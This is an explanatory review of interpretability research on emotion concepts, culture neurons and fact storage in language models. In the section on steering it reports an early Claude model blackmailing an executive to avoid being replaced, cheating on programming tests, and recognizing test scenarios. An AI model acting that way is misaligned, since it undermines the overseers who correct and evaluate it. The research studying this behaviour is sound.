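The attitudes people report in surveys also affect how they use words. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017) demonstrated this in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*. Psychologists had found that people are quicker to pair flowers with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones. To look for the same association in word vectors, Caliskan and colleagues compared the vector of each word w with those of pleasant words a and unpleasant words b:

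association(w) = average cos(w, a) − average cos(w, b)

Words for flowers were closer to pleasant words than words for insects were. The vectors also reproduced racial and gender biases. Names common among white Americans were closer to pleasant words than names common among Black Americans were, and women's names were closer to words about family than men's names were.

Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans (2019), in *The Geometry of Culture*, measured social class in a similar way. They subtracted the vector for "poor" from the vector for "rich", did the same with other such pairs, and averaged the differences into one direction. The position of a sport or a kind of music along this direction indicates how strongly writers associate it with wealth, and the positions broadly matched Americans' answers in a survey.

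Neither study could test whether a network uses such associations, since both looked only at word vectors.

### Directions for 171 emotions

Researchers found emotional structure in language long before large language models existed. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) traces this finding to Charles Osgood's studies in the 1950s. In those studies, people's ratings of words varied mainly in how good or bad the words seemed, which psychologists now call valence, and how active they seemed, now called arousal. Later work found valence, but not arousal, among the main dimensions of word vectors. In 2017, Radford and colleagues found a single neuron that tracked sentiment in a network trained only to predict the next byte of text.

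The most detailed study of emotions inside a language model came from Anthropic in April 2026. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for directions in the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless":

1. Claude wrote 12 stories on each of 100 topics for each emotion, or 205,200 in all. The prompt forbade the emotion's name and its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey it through things like behavior and dialogue.
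2. The researchers ran the stories through the model and averaged the residual stream over each story from the 50th token onward, by which point the emotion should be apparent.
3. They averaged the results for each emotion and subtracted the average for all emotions.
4. They collected activations on emotionally neutral dialogues, found the main directions in which these vary, and removed those directions from every emotion vector.

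They then checked that the vectors matched their emotions. Multiplying the "sad" vector by the unembedding matrix gave high scores to tokens such as "grief", "tears" and "lonely". The "sad" vector also became active when a user mentioned that a dog had died that morning but did not name a feeling.

In the most convincing check, two versions of a user's message differed by a single digit in the dose of Tylenol. The user wrote that they felt great after taking it and asked for help getting more. The "terrified" vector was more active in the later layers when the dose was 8,000 milligrams than when it was 1,000, even though the user sounded just as cheerful. A count of emotional words could not explain this difference, because it would be the same for both messages.

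The vectors mostly track the emotion relevant to the upcoming text, not anyone's lasting mood. Their values just before Claude's reply correlated more strongly with the reply's emotional tone (0.87) than their values at the end of the user's message did (0.59). Sofroniew and colleagues also trained a classifier to identify a speaker's underlying emotion even when the speaker hides it. It did well on dialogues like those in its training data, but on ordinary documents it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content, so they suspected it had learned quirks of that data.

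### What steering changed

The researchers tested whether Claude uses these vectors by adding them to its activations, which is called steering. In one experiment, Claude chose between pairs of activities, and the researchers ranked all 64 activities with Elo scores, the system used for chess players. Adding the "blissful" vector while Claude read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. Across 35 emotions, the effect of steering correlated strongly with how well each vector had predicted Claude's preferences without steering (r = 0.85). The researchers added the vectors at the words describing each activity, so steering may have worked by making the activity seem more or less pleasant.

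In another experiment, an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 played a company's email assistant. It learned that the company was about to replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair. Without steering, it blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector at 5% of the typical size of the activations raised this to 72%, and adding the "calm" vector at the same strength reduced it to zero. The experimenters used an early version because the finished one recognized the scenario as a test so often that it never attempted blackmail.

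The same two vectors also affected how often Claude cheated to pass the tests on programming tasks that had no honest solution. Raising the strength of "desperate" from −10% to +10% increased the cheating rate from about 5% to 70%, while "calm" had the opposite effect. Some steered runs showed no sign of desperation in their text, so reading them would not have revealed the cause.

Adding "desperate" and adding "calm" had opposite effects, which would not happen if the edits merely disrupted the model. Adding either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so the effects don't depend only on whether the emotion is good or bad. When "angry" was added strongly, Claude told the whole company about the affair, which gave up its leverage. These experiments are much better evidence that the model uses emotion concepts than any map of the vectors could be.

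### Emotion concepts are not evidence of feeling

None of this is evidence that Claude feels anything, because a model needs some encoding of fear to predict what a frightened character will say, whether or not it can be afraid. The emotion vectors respond to the emotions of users and fictional characters as well as those of Claude's own persona. Sofroniew and colleagues found separate encodings for the current speaker's emotions and the other speaker's, but none reserved for the assistant. They use "functional emotions" to mean behavior modeled on how people act under the influence of an emotion, and say the term does not imply subjective experience.

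The researchers think the model largely inherited these emotion concepts from pretraining, where it learned to predict how all sorts of characters behave. When they applied the same vectors to the base model, their activity just before a reply correlated with the finished model's at 0.83 for neutral questions and 0.67 for emotionally difficult ones. Post-training made "brooding" and "gloomy" more active at that point and "playful" and "exuberant" less so. The comparison assumes that each vector means the same thing in both models, because the researchers did not extract new ones from the base model.

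### The same geometry in other models

Sofroniew and colleagues also used principal component analysis to examine how the 171 vectors are arranged. This method finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the perpendicular direction along which it varies most, and so on. The first component accounted for about a quarter of the variance and ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism. Across the 45 emotions that people had rated in an older study, positions along the first component correlated with valence at 0.81, and positions along the second correlated with arousal at 0.66.

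*Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) explains that if different models arrange emotions in the same way, the arrangement may come from learning to predict text rather than from any one company's post-training.

*Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, June 2026) repeated the analysis on two small post-trained models, Apertus-8B and Google's Gemma-4-E4B. It used only nine stories per emotion, but each model wrote a set of stories and read both sets. Hollowell used a base model, Gemma 2 27B, with 205,200 new stories by Claude. The table also includes a version of that analysis that averages the stories' token embeddings, taken before any layer of the network has run.

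| Model | Correlation with valence | Correlation with arousal |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Apertus-8B, best layer | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Gemma-4-E4B, best layer | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| Gemma 2 27B (base) | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 2 27B, embeddings only | 0.48 | 0.18 |

The differences in valence between the four full models mean little. With only 45 rated emotions, the 95% confidence interval around Gemma 2's 0.72 runs from 0.54 to 0.85. Van der Ben and colleagues used a different set of human ratings and report results from each model's best layer, which slightly inflates their figures.

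The results were less uniform across layers. In Apertus, the first component had almost no correlation with valence in the first half of the network, but the correlation passed 0.60 by layer 21 of 32. In Gemma-4-E4B, the correlation peaked around layer 16 of 42 and then dropped, to near zero on one set of stories. The overall arrangement of the emotions changed much less between layers, so the model had probably not lost the information about valence, though valence was no longer the main way in which the vectors differed.

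*The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026) compared base and post-trained versions of Gemma 2 at three sizes. The correlation with valence was between 0.71 and 0.78 in all six models, and the tables of similarities between emotions were nearly identical before and after post-training. This supports the view that the geometry comes from pretraining, at least in this family of models.

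### How much of the geometry comes from the stories?

All these correlations could come from the content of the stories. Claude wrote each story to match an emotion word it was given, so the stories reflect what Claude associates with those words. Sad stories presumably contain more funerals and fewer parties than happy ones. Vectors made from the stories would then show which emotions have similar stories, regardless of what the network does when it reads them.

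Much of the evidence fits this explanation. Hollowell got a correlation of 0.48 with valence from the embeddings alone, so a good part of the valence axis reflects which words the stories contain. Hollowell also split the 100 topics in half and tried to match each emotion's stories on one half to the same emotion's stories on the other. With simple word counts, Hollowell found the right emotion out of 171 about 88% of the time, as often as with the language models' vectors.

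The correlation with arousal also depends on which model wrote the stories. Van der Ben and colleagues found correlations of up to 0.45 with stories written by Gemma, but no higher than 0.21 with stories written by Apertus, whichever model read them. The list of emotions matters too. When Hollowell repeated the analysis with random sets of 27 emotions, the typical correlation between the second component and arousal fell from 0.67 to 0.43.

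Sofroniew and colleagues did not find the geometry particularly surprising, and thought a simple embedding model applied to their stories might well produce it. Finding the same geometry in other models is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, especially when those models are given stories by the same author.

The explanation doesn't account for the Tylenol result or the effects of steering, though. It also doesn't account for the correlation with arousal in Gemma 2, which rose from 0.18 in the embeddings to 0.67 two thirds of the way through the network. The layers evidently combine words into something that the individual words don't provide. The most reasonable conclusion is that the valence axis is largely a fact about language that the models both encode and use.

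The vectors are also less precise than their names suggest. Hollowell searched 47,274 ordinary documents for the token that activated each vector most. For 53% of the emotions, that token was a number, a punctuation mark, a space or a function word such as "the", compared with 66% for random directions. Of the 148 top documents that contained the emotion's name, only 9 had their peak activation on that name. Still, the surrounding passages usually had the right emotional tone.

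### Searching for culture neurons

In 2025, two teams looked for neurons that encode culture. Namazifard and Galke (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, collected text from six cultures, including proverbs, survey statements and poetry. For each neuron in the feed-forward layers, they measured how often it was active on each culture's text, scaled the six rates to add up to 1, and calculated the entropy:

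entropy = −Σ qₘ · log₂ qₘ

Here qₘ is the scaled rate for culture m. A neuron that is active on 30% of the tokens in Persian text and 2% in text from each of the other five cultures has a scaled rate of 0.75 for Persian and 0.05 for each of the others, which gives an entropy of about 1.4 bits. A neuron equally active on all six has an entropy of 2.6 bits. The 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy counted as culture neurons.

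Some of these neurons might respond to the Persian language rather than Persian culture. To separate the two, Namazifard and Galke used Wikipedia articles to find language neurons in the same way, then removed them from the list. On average, 56.7% of the culture neurons remained. Switching these off made Llama 3.1 8B worse at predicting text from the matching culture but had little effect on its predictions of text from other cultures. Switching off random neurons had almost no effect.

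The subtraction doesn't fully separate culture from language. Poems and proverbs differ from encyclopedia articles in style as well as content, so a neuron that responds to informal Persian could be mislabeled as one for Persian culture. Namazifard and Galke report that no neuron was shared by all six cultures, but their method practically guarantees this, because it selects neurons with low entropy, and a neuron that responds equally to every culture has the highest possible entropy.

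Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, scored neurons by their effect on answers instead. They used multiple-choice questions in English about everyday life in 16 countries, so that language stayed the same while culture varied. The score multiplies a neuron's activation n by how steeply the probability P of the right answer rises with it:

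score = n · ∂P/∂n

This estimates how much P would fall if the neuron were set to zero. For a neuron with an activation of 2 and a slope of 0.03, the estimated fall is about 0.06.

A high score could also mean that a neuron helps with multiple-choice questions in general, so Yamamoto and colleagues subtracted each neuron's score on the same answer options without the question. They also discarded neurons that mattered for simple reading questions whose answer was a country named in the passage, since such neurons probably respond only to country names. Fewer than 1% of neurons remained. The table shows the effect of masking these neurons (setting them to zero) in two of the six models.

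| Test (score from guessing) | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma, masked | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday life in 16 countries (25) | 64.2 | 37.9 | 60.2 | 32.2 |
| Cultural knowledge, 45 countries (25) | 78.1 | 62.0 | 70.5 | 36.9 |
| Etiquette (33) | 58.5 | 52.0 | 47.7 | 37.7 |
| Common sense (20) | 79.7 | 75.1 | 76.7 | 52.0 |
| Recognizing paraphrases (50) | 78.0 | 78.7 | 73.9 | 69.4 |

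Masking the same number of random neurons lowered Gemma's score on the questions about everyday life by less than one point. Those questions covered education, family and holidays, while the experimenters had chosen their target neurons using questions about food, work and sport, so the target neurons matter for more than the facts used to find them. Masking the target neurons in Gemma mostly harmed cultural knowledge. In Llama, it harmed common sense almost as much, and the few questions in the common-sense test that are really about culture can explain only a little of that drop.

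The two teams identified different neurons. Namazifard and Galke found theirs mostly in the upper layers, whereas Yamamoto and colleagues found theirs in the lower and middle layers. When Yamamoto and colleagues tried the entropy method on Gemma 3 12B, they could not reproduce its results, and switching off the neurons it selected hardly changed the model's answers. They suspect that those neurons respond to token sequences typical of a culture, and so affect text prediction more than answers to questions.

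### Knowledge or a switch

A culture neuron could help encode a fact, such as what people in Iran eat for breakfast, or act as a switch that puts the model into an "Iranian" mode. Yamamoto and colleagues reasoned that a switch should matter for nearly every question. Their top neuron in Gemma 3 12B scored positive on only 29% of them, spread over many topics and countries. The top neuron for Iran scored positive on 38% of the questions about Iran and also scored high on questions about Azerbaijan. They concluded that the neurons encode pieces of knowledge.

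The scores are evidence against a simple switch, but they don't show that the neurons store the knowledge. The top neuron in Gemma is one number in an attention query, which determines which earlier tokens a head takes information from. Such a neuron seems more likely to help retrieve information than to store it.

Masking has the same limitation. It shows that an answer depends on a neuron, but not that the neuron stores the knowledge behind the answer. Neurons in the lower layers are especially hard to interpret this way, because all the layers above them build on their output. A better test would record a neuron's value while the model processes a question about Mexico, then insert that value while it processes the same question about Iran. If the model then gave the Mexican answer, the neuron would at least carry information about which culture is relevant.

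Masking the neurons for Mexico harmed answers about Mexico most, and tended to harm answers about Spain more than those about most other countries. Models apparently use some of the same neurons for historically or geographically related cultures, much as distributed representations of similar animals overlap. This could be one reason models underestimate how much norms differ between societies, though neither team tested it.

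### Values and moral judgments

Schramowski and colleagues looked for moral judgments inside BERT in *Large pre-trained language models contain human-like biases of what is right and wrong to do* (2022). They applied principal component analysis to the model's vectors for phrases about actions, and the first component ordered the actions roughly as people did when asked what one should and shouldn't do. This meets Harding's condition about information, but not the condition about use. The result is also similar enough to the one for emotions to raise the same doubt, since "help" and "kill" differ in pleasantness as well as in morality.

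The masking experiments give better-controlled evidence about use, but they address a narrower question. Yamamoto and colleagues tested whether models could judge if a behavior is acceptable in a given country and predict how people there answer a survey about their values. In five of the six models, masking the culture neurons lowered scores on the questions about acceptable behavior significantly more than masking random neurons did. On the survey, this was true of only three models, and two of the others improved slightly.

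They then chose neurons using etiquette questions instead of questions about everyday life. Masking these neurons also damaged factual knowledge about cultures, so the same neurons seem to support both kinds of knowledge. But the etiquette questions test a model's knowledge of what people approve of, not whether it acts accordingly.

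## Where facts are stored in the parameters

Researchers who study single facts, such as the Space Needle being in Seattle, have to find out whether a part of a model stores the fact or only helps to retrieve it. The same problem arises with culture neurons.

A model's storage of a fact is localized if a few identifiable parameters hold that fact and little else. Deleting those parameters should remove the fact, however someone asks about it, and leave other facts intact. Storage is distributed if many parameters hold the fact together and also hold other facts. Then no small deletion removes only that fact, and larger deletions gradually damage many facts. A model could also store several localized copies of a fact, in which case deleting one might change nothing.

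Most of the evidence comes from damaging or changing parts of a network. This evidence can mislead because the model may not need a part that holds a fact, and changing a part that doesn't hold the fact can still change the answer. Suppose that one neuron recognizes the name "Space Needle", a matrix in a later layer supplies "Seattle", and an attention head carries the answer to the end of the prompt. The model needs all three to recall the fact, but only the matrix holds it. An experimenter could make the model answer "Paris" by changing only the attention head. If a second matrix holds the same fact, the model no longer needs the first one, even though the first one still holds it.

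### Feed-forward layers as memories

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, pointed out that a feed-forward layer does almost the same calculation as looking something up in a memory. If f is the simple function between its two matrices, and one leaves out the added constants, the layer computes

FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V = Σᵢ f(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

Each row kᵢ of the first matrix is a key, and the matching row vᵢ of the second is its value. If the input matches k₁ with a strength of 3, k₂ with a strength of 1, and no other keys, the layer adds 3v₁ + v₂ to the residual stream. Each key-value pair is one neuron. These keys and values are parameters, unlike those in attention, which are activations.

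To learn what activates the keys, Geva and colleagues sampled 160 of the 65,536 keys in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia. Graduate students looked for patterns in the 25 passages that activated each key most, and they found at least one for every key. In lower layers the passages often ended in the same word, such as "substitutes", while in upper layers they tended to share a topic, such as television shows. The values were harder to interpret. Even in the upper layers, a value's highest-scoring token matched the next token in its key's top passage at most about 3.5% of the time, compared with 0.0004% for a random guess.

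Most of these patterns are not facts, and the layer uses many of them at once. A typical passage activated hundreds of the 4,096 neurons in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top prediction differed from every individual neuron's top prediction.

### The stages of recall

After "Beats Music is owned by", a model should predict "Apple". Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied how GPT-2 and GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, answer about 1,200 such prompts each. Their work and related studies led to this account:

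1. Early attention layers gather the parts of the subject's name at its last token, here "Music".
2. Early feed-forward layers add many facts about the subject to the vector at that token.
3. The relation, "is owned by", reaches the last token of the prompt, where later attention heads use it to extract the right fact from the subject's vector.

To test the second stage, the experimenters multiplied the subject's vector by the unembedding matrix and looked at the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For "Iron Man", these included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "armor". In the upper layers, nearly half of the 50 tokens were words from Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Canceling the output of the early feed-forward layers reduced this share by about 88%, while canceling attention reduced it by less than 30%.

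The third stage was tested by checking what attention adds at the end of the prompt. In 68.2% of GPT-2's prompts, the top token of at least one attention update was the final answer, compared with 31.3% for feed-forward updates. The answer ranked on average about 1,000th in the subject's vector, so attention did not simply copy the most prominent token.

Attention parameters also seem to hold some facts. In 30% of these extractions in GPT-2 and 39% in GPT-J, an attention head's own matrices linked the subject to the answer.

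### Knowledge neurons

The early case for localized storage rested on single neurons. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for neurons in BERT behind facts such as Dublin being the capital of Ireland. They raised each neuron's activation from zero to its normal value w̄ and added up the effect on the probability P of the right answer:

score = w̄ · ∫₀¹ ∂P(αw̄)/∂w dα

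The researchers kept only neurons that scored high for most of the prompts about the same fact, to exclude those that respond only to a particular wording. This left an average of 4.1 "knowledge neurons" per fact. Setting their activations to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31%. Doing the same to neurons chosen only for being highly active changed the probability by less than 2%.

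The number of neurons is small partly because Dai and colleagues adjusted their threshold until the average fell between two and five. Without these neurons, BERT still gave the correct answer about 71% of its original probability, so much of the recall must depend on other parts of the model. Two facts about the same relation, such as two capitals, shared 1.2 neurons on average, compared with 0.1 for facts about different relations. Some of the neurons may therefore encode the relation instead of the fact.

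### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the layers that matter for a fact instead of the neurons. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times:

1. Run it on "The Space Needle is in downtown" and save all the activations.
2. Add random noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle" and run it again, which usually makes the model lose the answer.
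3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one of the saved activations, and measure how much of the probability of "Seattle" comes back.

In the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts. Restoring one vector at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, brought back 8.7 points. Restoring feed-forward outputs at the same token brought back up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs brought back only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network recall facts about a subject as the model processes the end of the subject's name.

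Causal tracing restores activations, so it shows where information is present during one run but not which parameters it came from.

### Rewriting a fact in one matrix

Meng and colleagues tested the parameters by editing them. They treated the second matrix of a feed-forward layer, W, as a memory that turns a key k for the subject into a value v. For the key, they averaged the neuron activations at the subject's last token over several texts. For the value, they used gradient descent to find a vector that makes the model give the new answer. Then they changed W so that it returns v when it receives k. For a key of length 1, the simplest version of this edit is

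W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ

The term v − Wk is the difference between the output they want and the current one. Suppose the key for the Space Needle is (1, 0) and the key for the Louvre is (0, 1), and that (1, 0) as an output means Seattle and (0, 1) means Paris. A matrix that stores both locations correctly is W = [1 0; 0 1], where the semicolon separates the rows. To move the Space Needle to Paris, set k = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1). The difference v − Wk is then (−1, 1), and

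W′ = [1 0; 0 1] + [−1 0; 1 0] = [0 0; 1 1]

The new matrix gives (0, 1), or Paris, for the Space Needle, and still gives (0, 1) for the Louvre. For any other input x, the output changes by (v − Wk)(k · x), so it stays the same only if x is perpendicular to k. If Pike Place Market, also in Seattle, had the key (0.8, 0.6), the old matrix would return (0.8, 0.6), which is closer to Seattle, but the new one would return (0, 1.4), which means Paris. The full method reduces such side effects by replacing kᵀ with a multiple of (C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where C summarizes the keys that occur in Wikipedia text.

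The table shows how well this rank-one edit worked on 7,500 false facts in GPT-2. The first two columns give the percentage of cases in which the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the correct one. The third gives the percentage of similar subjects for which the correct answer still had the higher probability.

| Method | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
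| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Changing knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Rank-one edit | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that Curie had invented the first vaccine. The edit did not change the field the model gave for Robert Millikan, another physicist. Changing knowledge neurons hardly worked, which is further evidence that those neurons do not hold the facts. A later version of rank-one editing can change up to 10,000 facts, according to *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (2023).

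The edits are less complete than these scores suggest. Meng and colleagues note that changing "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" does not change "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", which requires a second edit. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) cites evidence that edits often fail to carry over to related questions. For example, a model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris might not place it in France. These failures would be surprising if every answer about the building's location came from a single record.

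### Edits work almost anywhere

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that causal tracing results barely predicted how well edits worked on 652 facts that GPT-J had learned, even though editing should work best where tracing points if that is where the model stores the fact. Researchers usually edited layers 4 to 9 of GPT-J's 28 layers, but tracing pointed to layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20 for many of the facts. At layer 6, the usual choice for a rank-one edit, the correlation between the tracing effect and the edit's success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

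Part of the reason is that rank-one edits nearly always succeeded. The average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. Success varied more when Hase and colleagues tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, but tracing still explained at most an additional 3.2% of the variation.

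If an edit can succeed in a layer where tracing finds no sign of the fact, a successful edit is not evidence that the layer stored the fact. Hase and colleagues suggest that changing one layer can override what other layers contribute: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They still think tracing helps show where facts appear in the activations, but they consider this a separate question from where an edit would work best.

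### Several routes to the same fact

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, asked which layers a model needs to recall a fact. For each of two models, they used 2,000 prompts that the model answered correctly, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". The experiment had three steps:

1. Copy the activations at "Angela Merkel" from one layer into all later layers, so that the later layers can add nothing more there. The earliest layer at which the model still answers "German" is where recall is complete.
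2. Look for a path to that layer that skips as many layers as possible, by passing the output of one layer directly to a later one. Fill the skipped layers with activations from the same prompt about Bill Gates, for whom the answer is "English".
3. Search again without the limit from the first step, to see whether a different path through later layers also works.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
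| Layers in the model | 32 | 36 |
| Layer where recall is complete (average) | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| Layers in the path, counting the embedding | 5.9 | 8.0 |
| Facts with an alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Layer where the alternative path ends | 13.9 | 18.1 |
| Layers in the alternative path | 9.5 | 10.5 |

For most facts, no single layer was enough. Paths skipped at least one layer for 33.1% of facts in Llama and 78.6% in Qwen, so most Llama paths used every layer up to the end of the path. The alternative paths skipped many more layers. For about a third of prompts in each model, joining the beginning of the first path to the end of the alternative one also gave the right answer.

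The last vector on a path often wasn't enough by itself to produce the right answer. When the experimenters put it into all the later layers but filled every earlier layer with Bill Gates activations, Llama answered wrongly in 44.5% of cases and Qwen in 56.1%. Processing later words in the prompt apparently required some information from earlier layers.

Hochman and colleagues think this explains the mismatch that Hase and colleagues found. If recall takes several steps, an edit can succeed by changing a layer that performs any necessary step, whether or not that layer stores the fact.

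Hochman and colleagues also conclude that models store each fact across several layers, but this does not quite follow. A layer may be necessary because it puts a name into a form that the next layer can use, without holding anything about the person's mother tongue. The alternative paths appeared only under intervention, so the researchers can't tell whether models ever use them in normal operation or whether they are leftovers from training. Where these paths end also depends on what fills the skipped layers. When the filler was activations from the path itself instead of the Bill Gates prompt, the alternative paths ended three or four layers later, though paths had about the same number of layers. The search may also have missed some paths, because it tried only two endpoints per fact and did not test every combination of layers.

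### Different questions, different parameters

Elhelo and colleagues tested whether language models, like a database, use the same stored fact to name the capital of France and to judge whether Paris is the capital. They followed 230 facts through 105 published checkpoints from the training of OLMo-3-7B, asking about each fact in six ways, including open questions, multiple choice and true-or-false judgments. If all six ways drew on one store, a model that knew a fact in one form should also know it in any other form it had learned to handle. This prediction failed in 47.9% of 1,031 cases, and in 50.3% of cases for a 32-billion-parameter model.

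A single store could produce some of these failures, because a model may store a fact strongly enough to pick the right option from a list but not to produce the answer itself. Consistent with this, facts that a model first showed it knew on multiple-choice or true-or-false questions carried over less often than facts it first produced itself.

Elhelo and colleagues therefore also searched the parameters of four post-trained models. For each fact and type of question, they trained a mask to select a small set of neurons and attention heads. Removing the set should stop the model from giving the answer. When a placeholder replaces the subject's name, restoring the set's normal activations should bring the answer back. Neither change should affect other facts, or the same fact in other types of question.

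Every model had such sets. In OLMo-2-7B, for facts about countries' official languages, removing the set for one type of question lowered accuracy on that type by 29% to 89%. Accuracy on the same fact in other types of question, and on other facts in the same type, fell by at most 8%. Restoring the set's activations recovered at least 69% of the accuracy lost because of the placeholder.

The models could partly compensate for the damage by reasoning in writing before they answered. In tests on the locations of landmarks, removing the set for the type of question being asked lowered the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B by 20% to 72% when it answered directly, but only by 12% to 30% when it reasoned first. Removing the set for another type of question did more harm when the model reasoned first. Written reasoning apparently lets a model reach the same fact through other parameters.

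It is less clear whether each set stores its own copy of the fact. The training rewarded masks for being separate, so the result shows that separate sets exist but doesn't rule out a common store. Several sets could read the fact from one store and adapt it to different types of question. Restoring their activations would then bring back the answer because those activations already contained the fact from the common store.

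### How many facts can share one matrix

A matrix can hold many facts without reserving any of its entries for one of them. Give each fact j a key kⱼ and a value vⱼ, and add up one product per fact:

W = Σⱼ vⱼkⱼᵀ

Looking up fact i then gives

Wkᵢ = vᵢ(kᵢ · kᵢ) + Σⱼ vⱼ(kⱼ · kᵢ), for all j other than i

The first term is the right value, and the second is cross-talk from the other facts. Cross-talk disappears if all the keys are perpendicular, but a little overlap does no harm, as with features in superposition. Suppose a matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns stores 10,000 facts, with random keys and values of length 1. If we compare the output with every possible value, the right one scores about 1, and cross-talk typically changes each score by only √10,000 / 1,000 = 0.1. The right value therefore nearly always scores highest, even though each of the matrix's million entries combines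 contributions from all 10,000 facts.

One can still change a single fact in this matrix by subtracting its old product and adding a new one. This changes nearly every entry but hardly alters the other answers. Rank-one editing can therefore succeed even when storage is fully distributed. Its success shows that a fact can have its own direction in a layer, but not that the fact has its own parameters.

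Real feed-forward layers also apply a nonlinear function. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, construct a layer similar to those in current models and calculate how many facts it can hold. If F is the number of facts, m the number of neurons and d the length of the input vector, and the keys and values point in evenly spread directions, the right answer beats every other by a margin of at least

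1 − c · √(F · log F / (m · d))

where c is a constant. The margin stays positive as long as the layer has on the order of F · log F parameters, and no other design could need fundamentally fewer. With one fact per neuron, the layer could hold only m facts, however long its vectors are. Trained language models seem to store facts at close to the best possible rate, about 2 bits per parameter according to research cited in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which is hard to reconcile with one fact per neuron.

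A layer inside a transformer must also tolerate small errors in its input, because attention supplies a slightly inaccurate key. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) found a trade-off between how many facts a layer holds and how easily the rest of the transformer can use them.

Both teams also edited facts by replacing a whole feed-forward layer. Garcia and colleagues used this method to change 10% of the facts in a one-layer transformer that had learned who wrote which books. Their edits scored 0.999 on a combined measure of whether the new facts worked, carried over to paraphrases and left other facts unchanged. The best existing editing method scored 0.550. Replacing the layer was easy to arrange because the model had only one layer to hold its facts. The theory also covers a single layer, and the best layers that Garcia and colleagues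 constructed needed 6 to 10 times as many parameters as ones trained by gradient descent. The theory shows what a feed-forward layer can do, but large models may use a different method.

### What remains of the localist view

Some weaker forms of localization have good support. Causal tracing, removing layers and searching for paths all suggest that a model recalls much of what it knows about a subject in its early to middle layers, at the end of the subject's name. Feed-forward layers contribute most at this stage.

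Single neurons may also identify particular subjects. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, searched the base model Qwen2.5-7B for neurons that respond strongly and consistently to one person or place, whatever the prompt says about them. For 99% of 200 well-known subjects, the best candidate neuron was in the first six of 28 layers. Most spelling variants of "Barack Obama" led to the same neuron, and the neurons for the FBI and Paris were similarly stable across acronyms and languages.

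To test what such a neuron does, the experimenters replaced the name in a question with X, as in "Who is the spouse of X?". They gave X the average activations of all the subjects and then activated one subject's neuron, such as Obama's. On 109 questions that the model could answer from the name, activating the right neuron put the correct answer among the top five predictions 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% for another subject's neuron. The experimenters chose the activation strength separately for each subject, which probably improved the result.

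They also multiplied the neuron's activation by −3. This reduced the model's recall of facts about Obama to 12% of normal on their scale and left its recall of facts about Donald Trump almost unchanged. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed a test of this kind. But multiplying by −3 reverses a neuron's contribution instead of just removing it, so the result is better evidence that the neuron can block recall than that the model needs the neuron for recall.

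Obama's neuron gives the model access to many facts about Obama, so it works more like an index entry than a record of any one fact. A model could have such localized entries while the facts themselves are spread over many shared parameters. It is uncertain how common these entries are, since Yona and colleagues tested only famous subjects and found weaker effects in the other six models.

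## How much the parameters hold, and whether facts and rules share weights

To measure how much a network can store, experimenters need training data whose information content they know exactly. Nobody knows this for ordinary text, so they generate synthetic data.

### Counting bits

In a 2024 paper from the *Physics of Language Models* series, Allen-Zhu and Li trained networks on biographies of invented people. They gave each person a gender, birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, chosen at random from fixed lists. Specifying one of 200 possible birth cities takes log₂ 200 ≈ 7.6 bits, and specifying all six attributes takes 47.6 bits per person. Picking a million names out of 160 million possible ones adds about 7.3 bits each, so a million biographies contain about 55 million bits, however wordy their sentences are.

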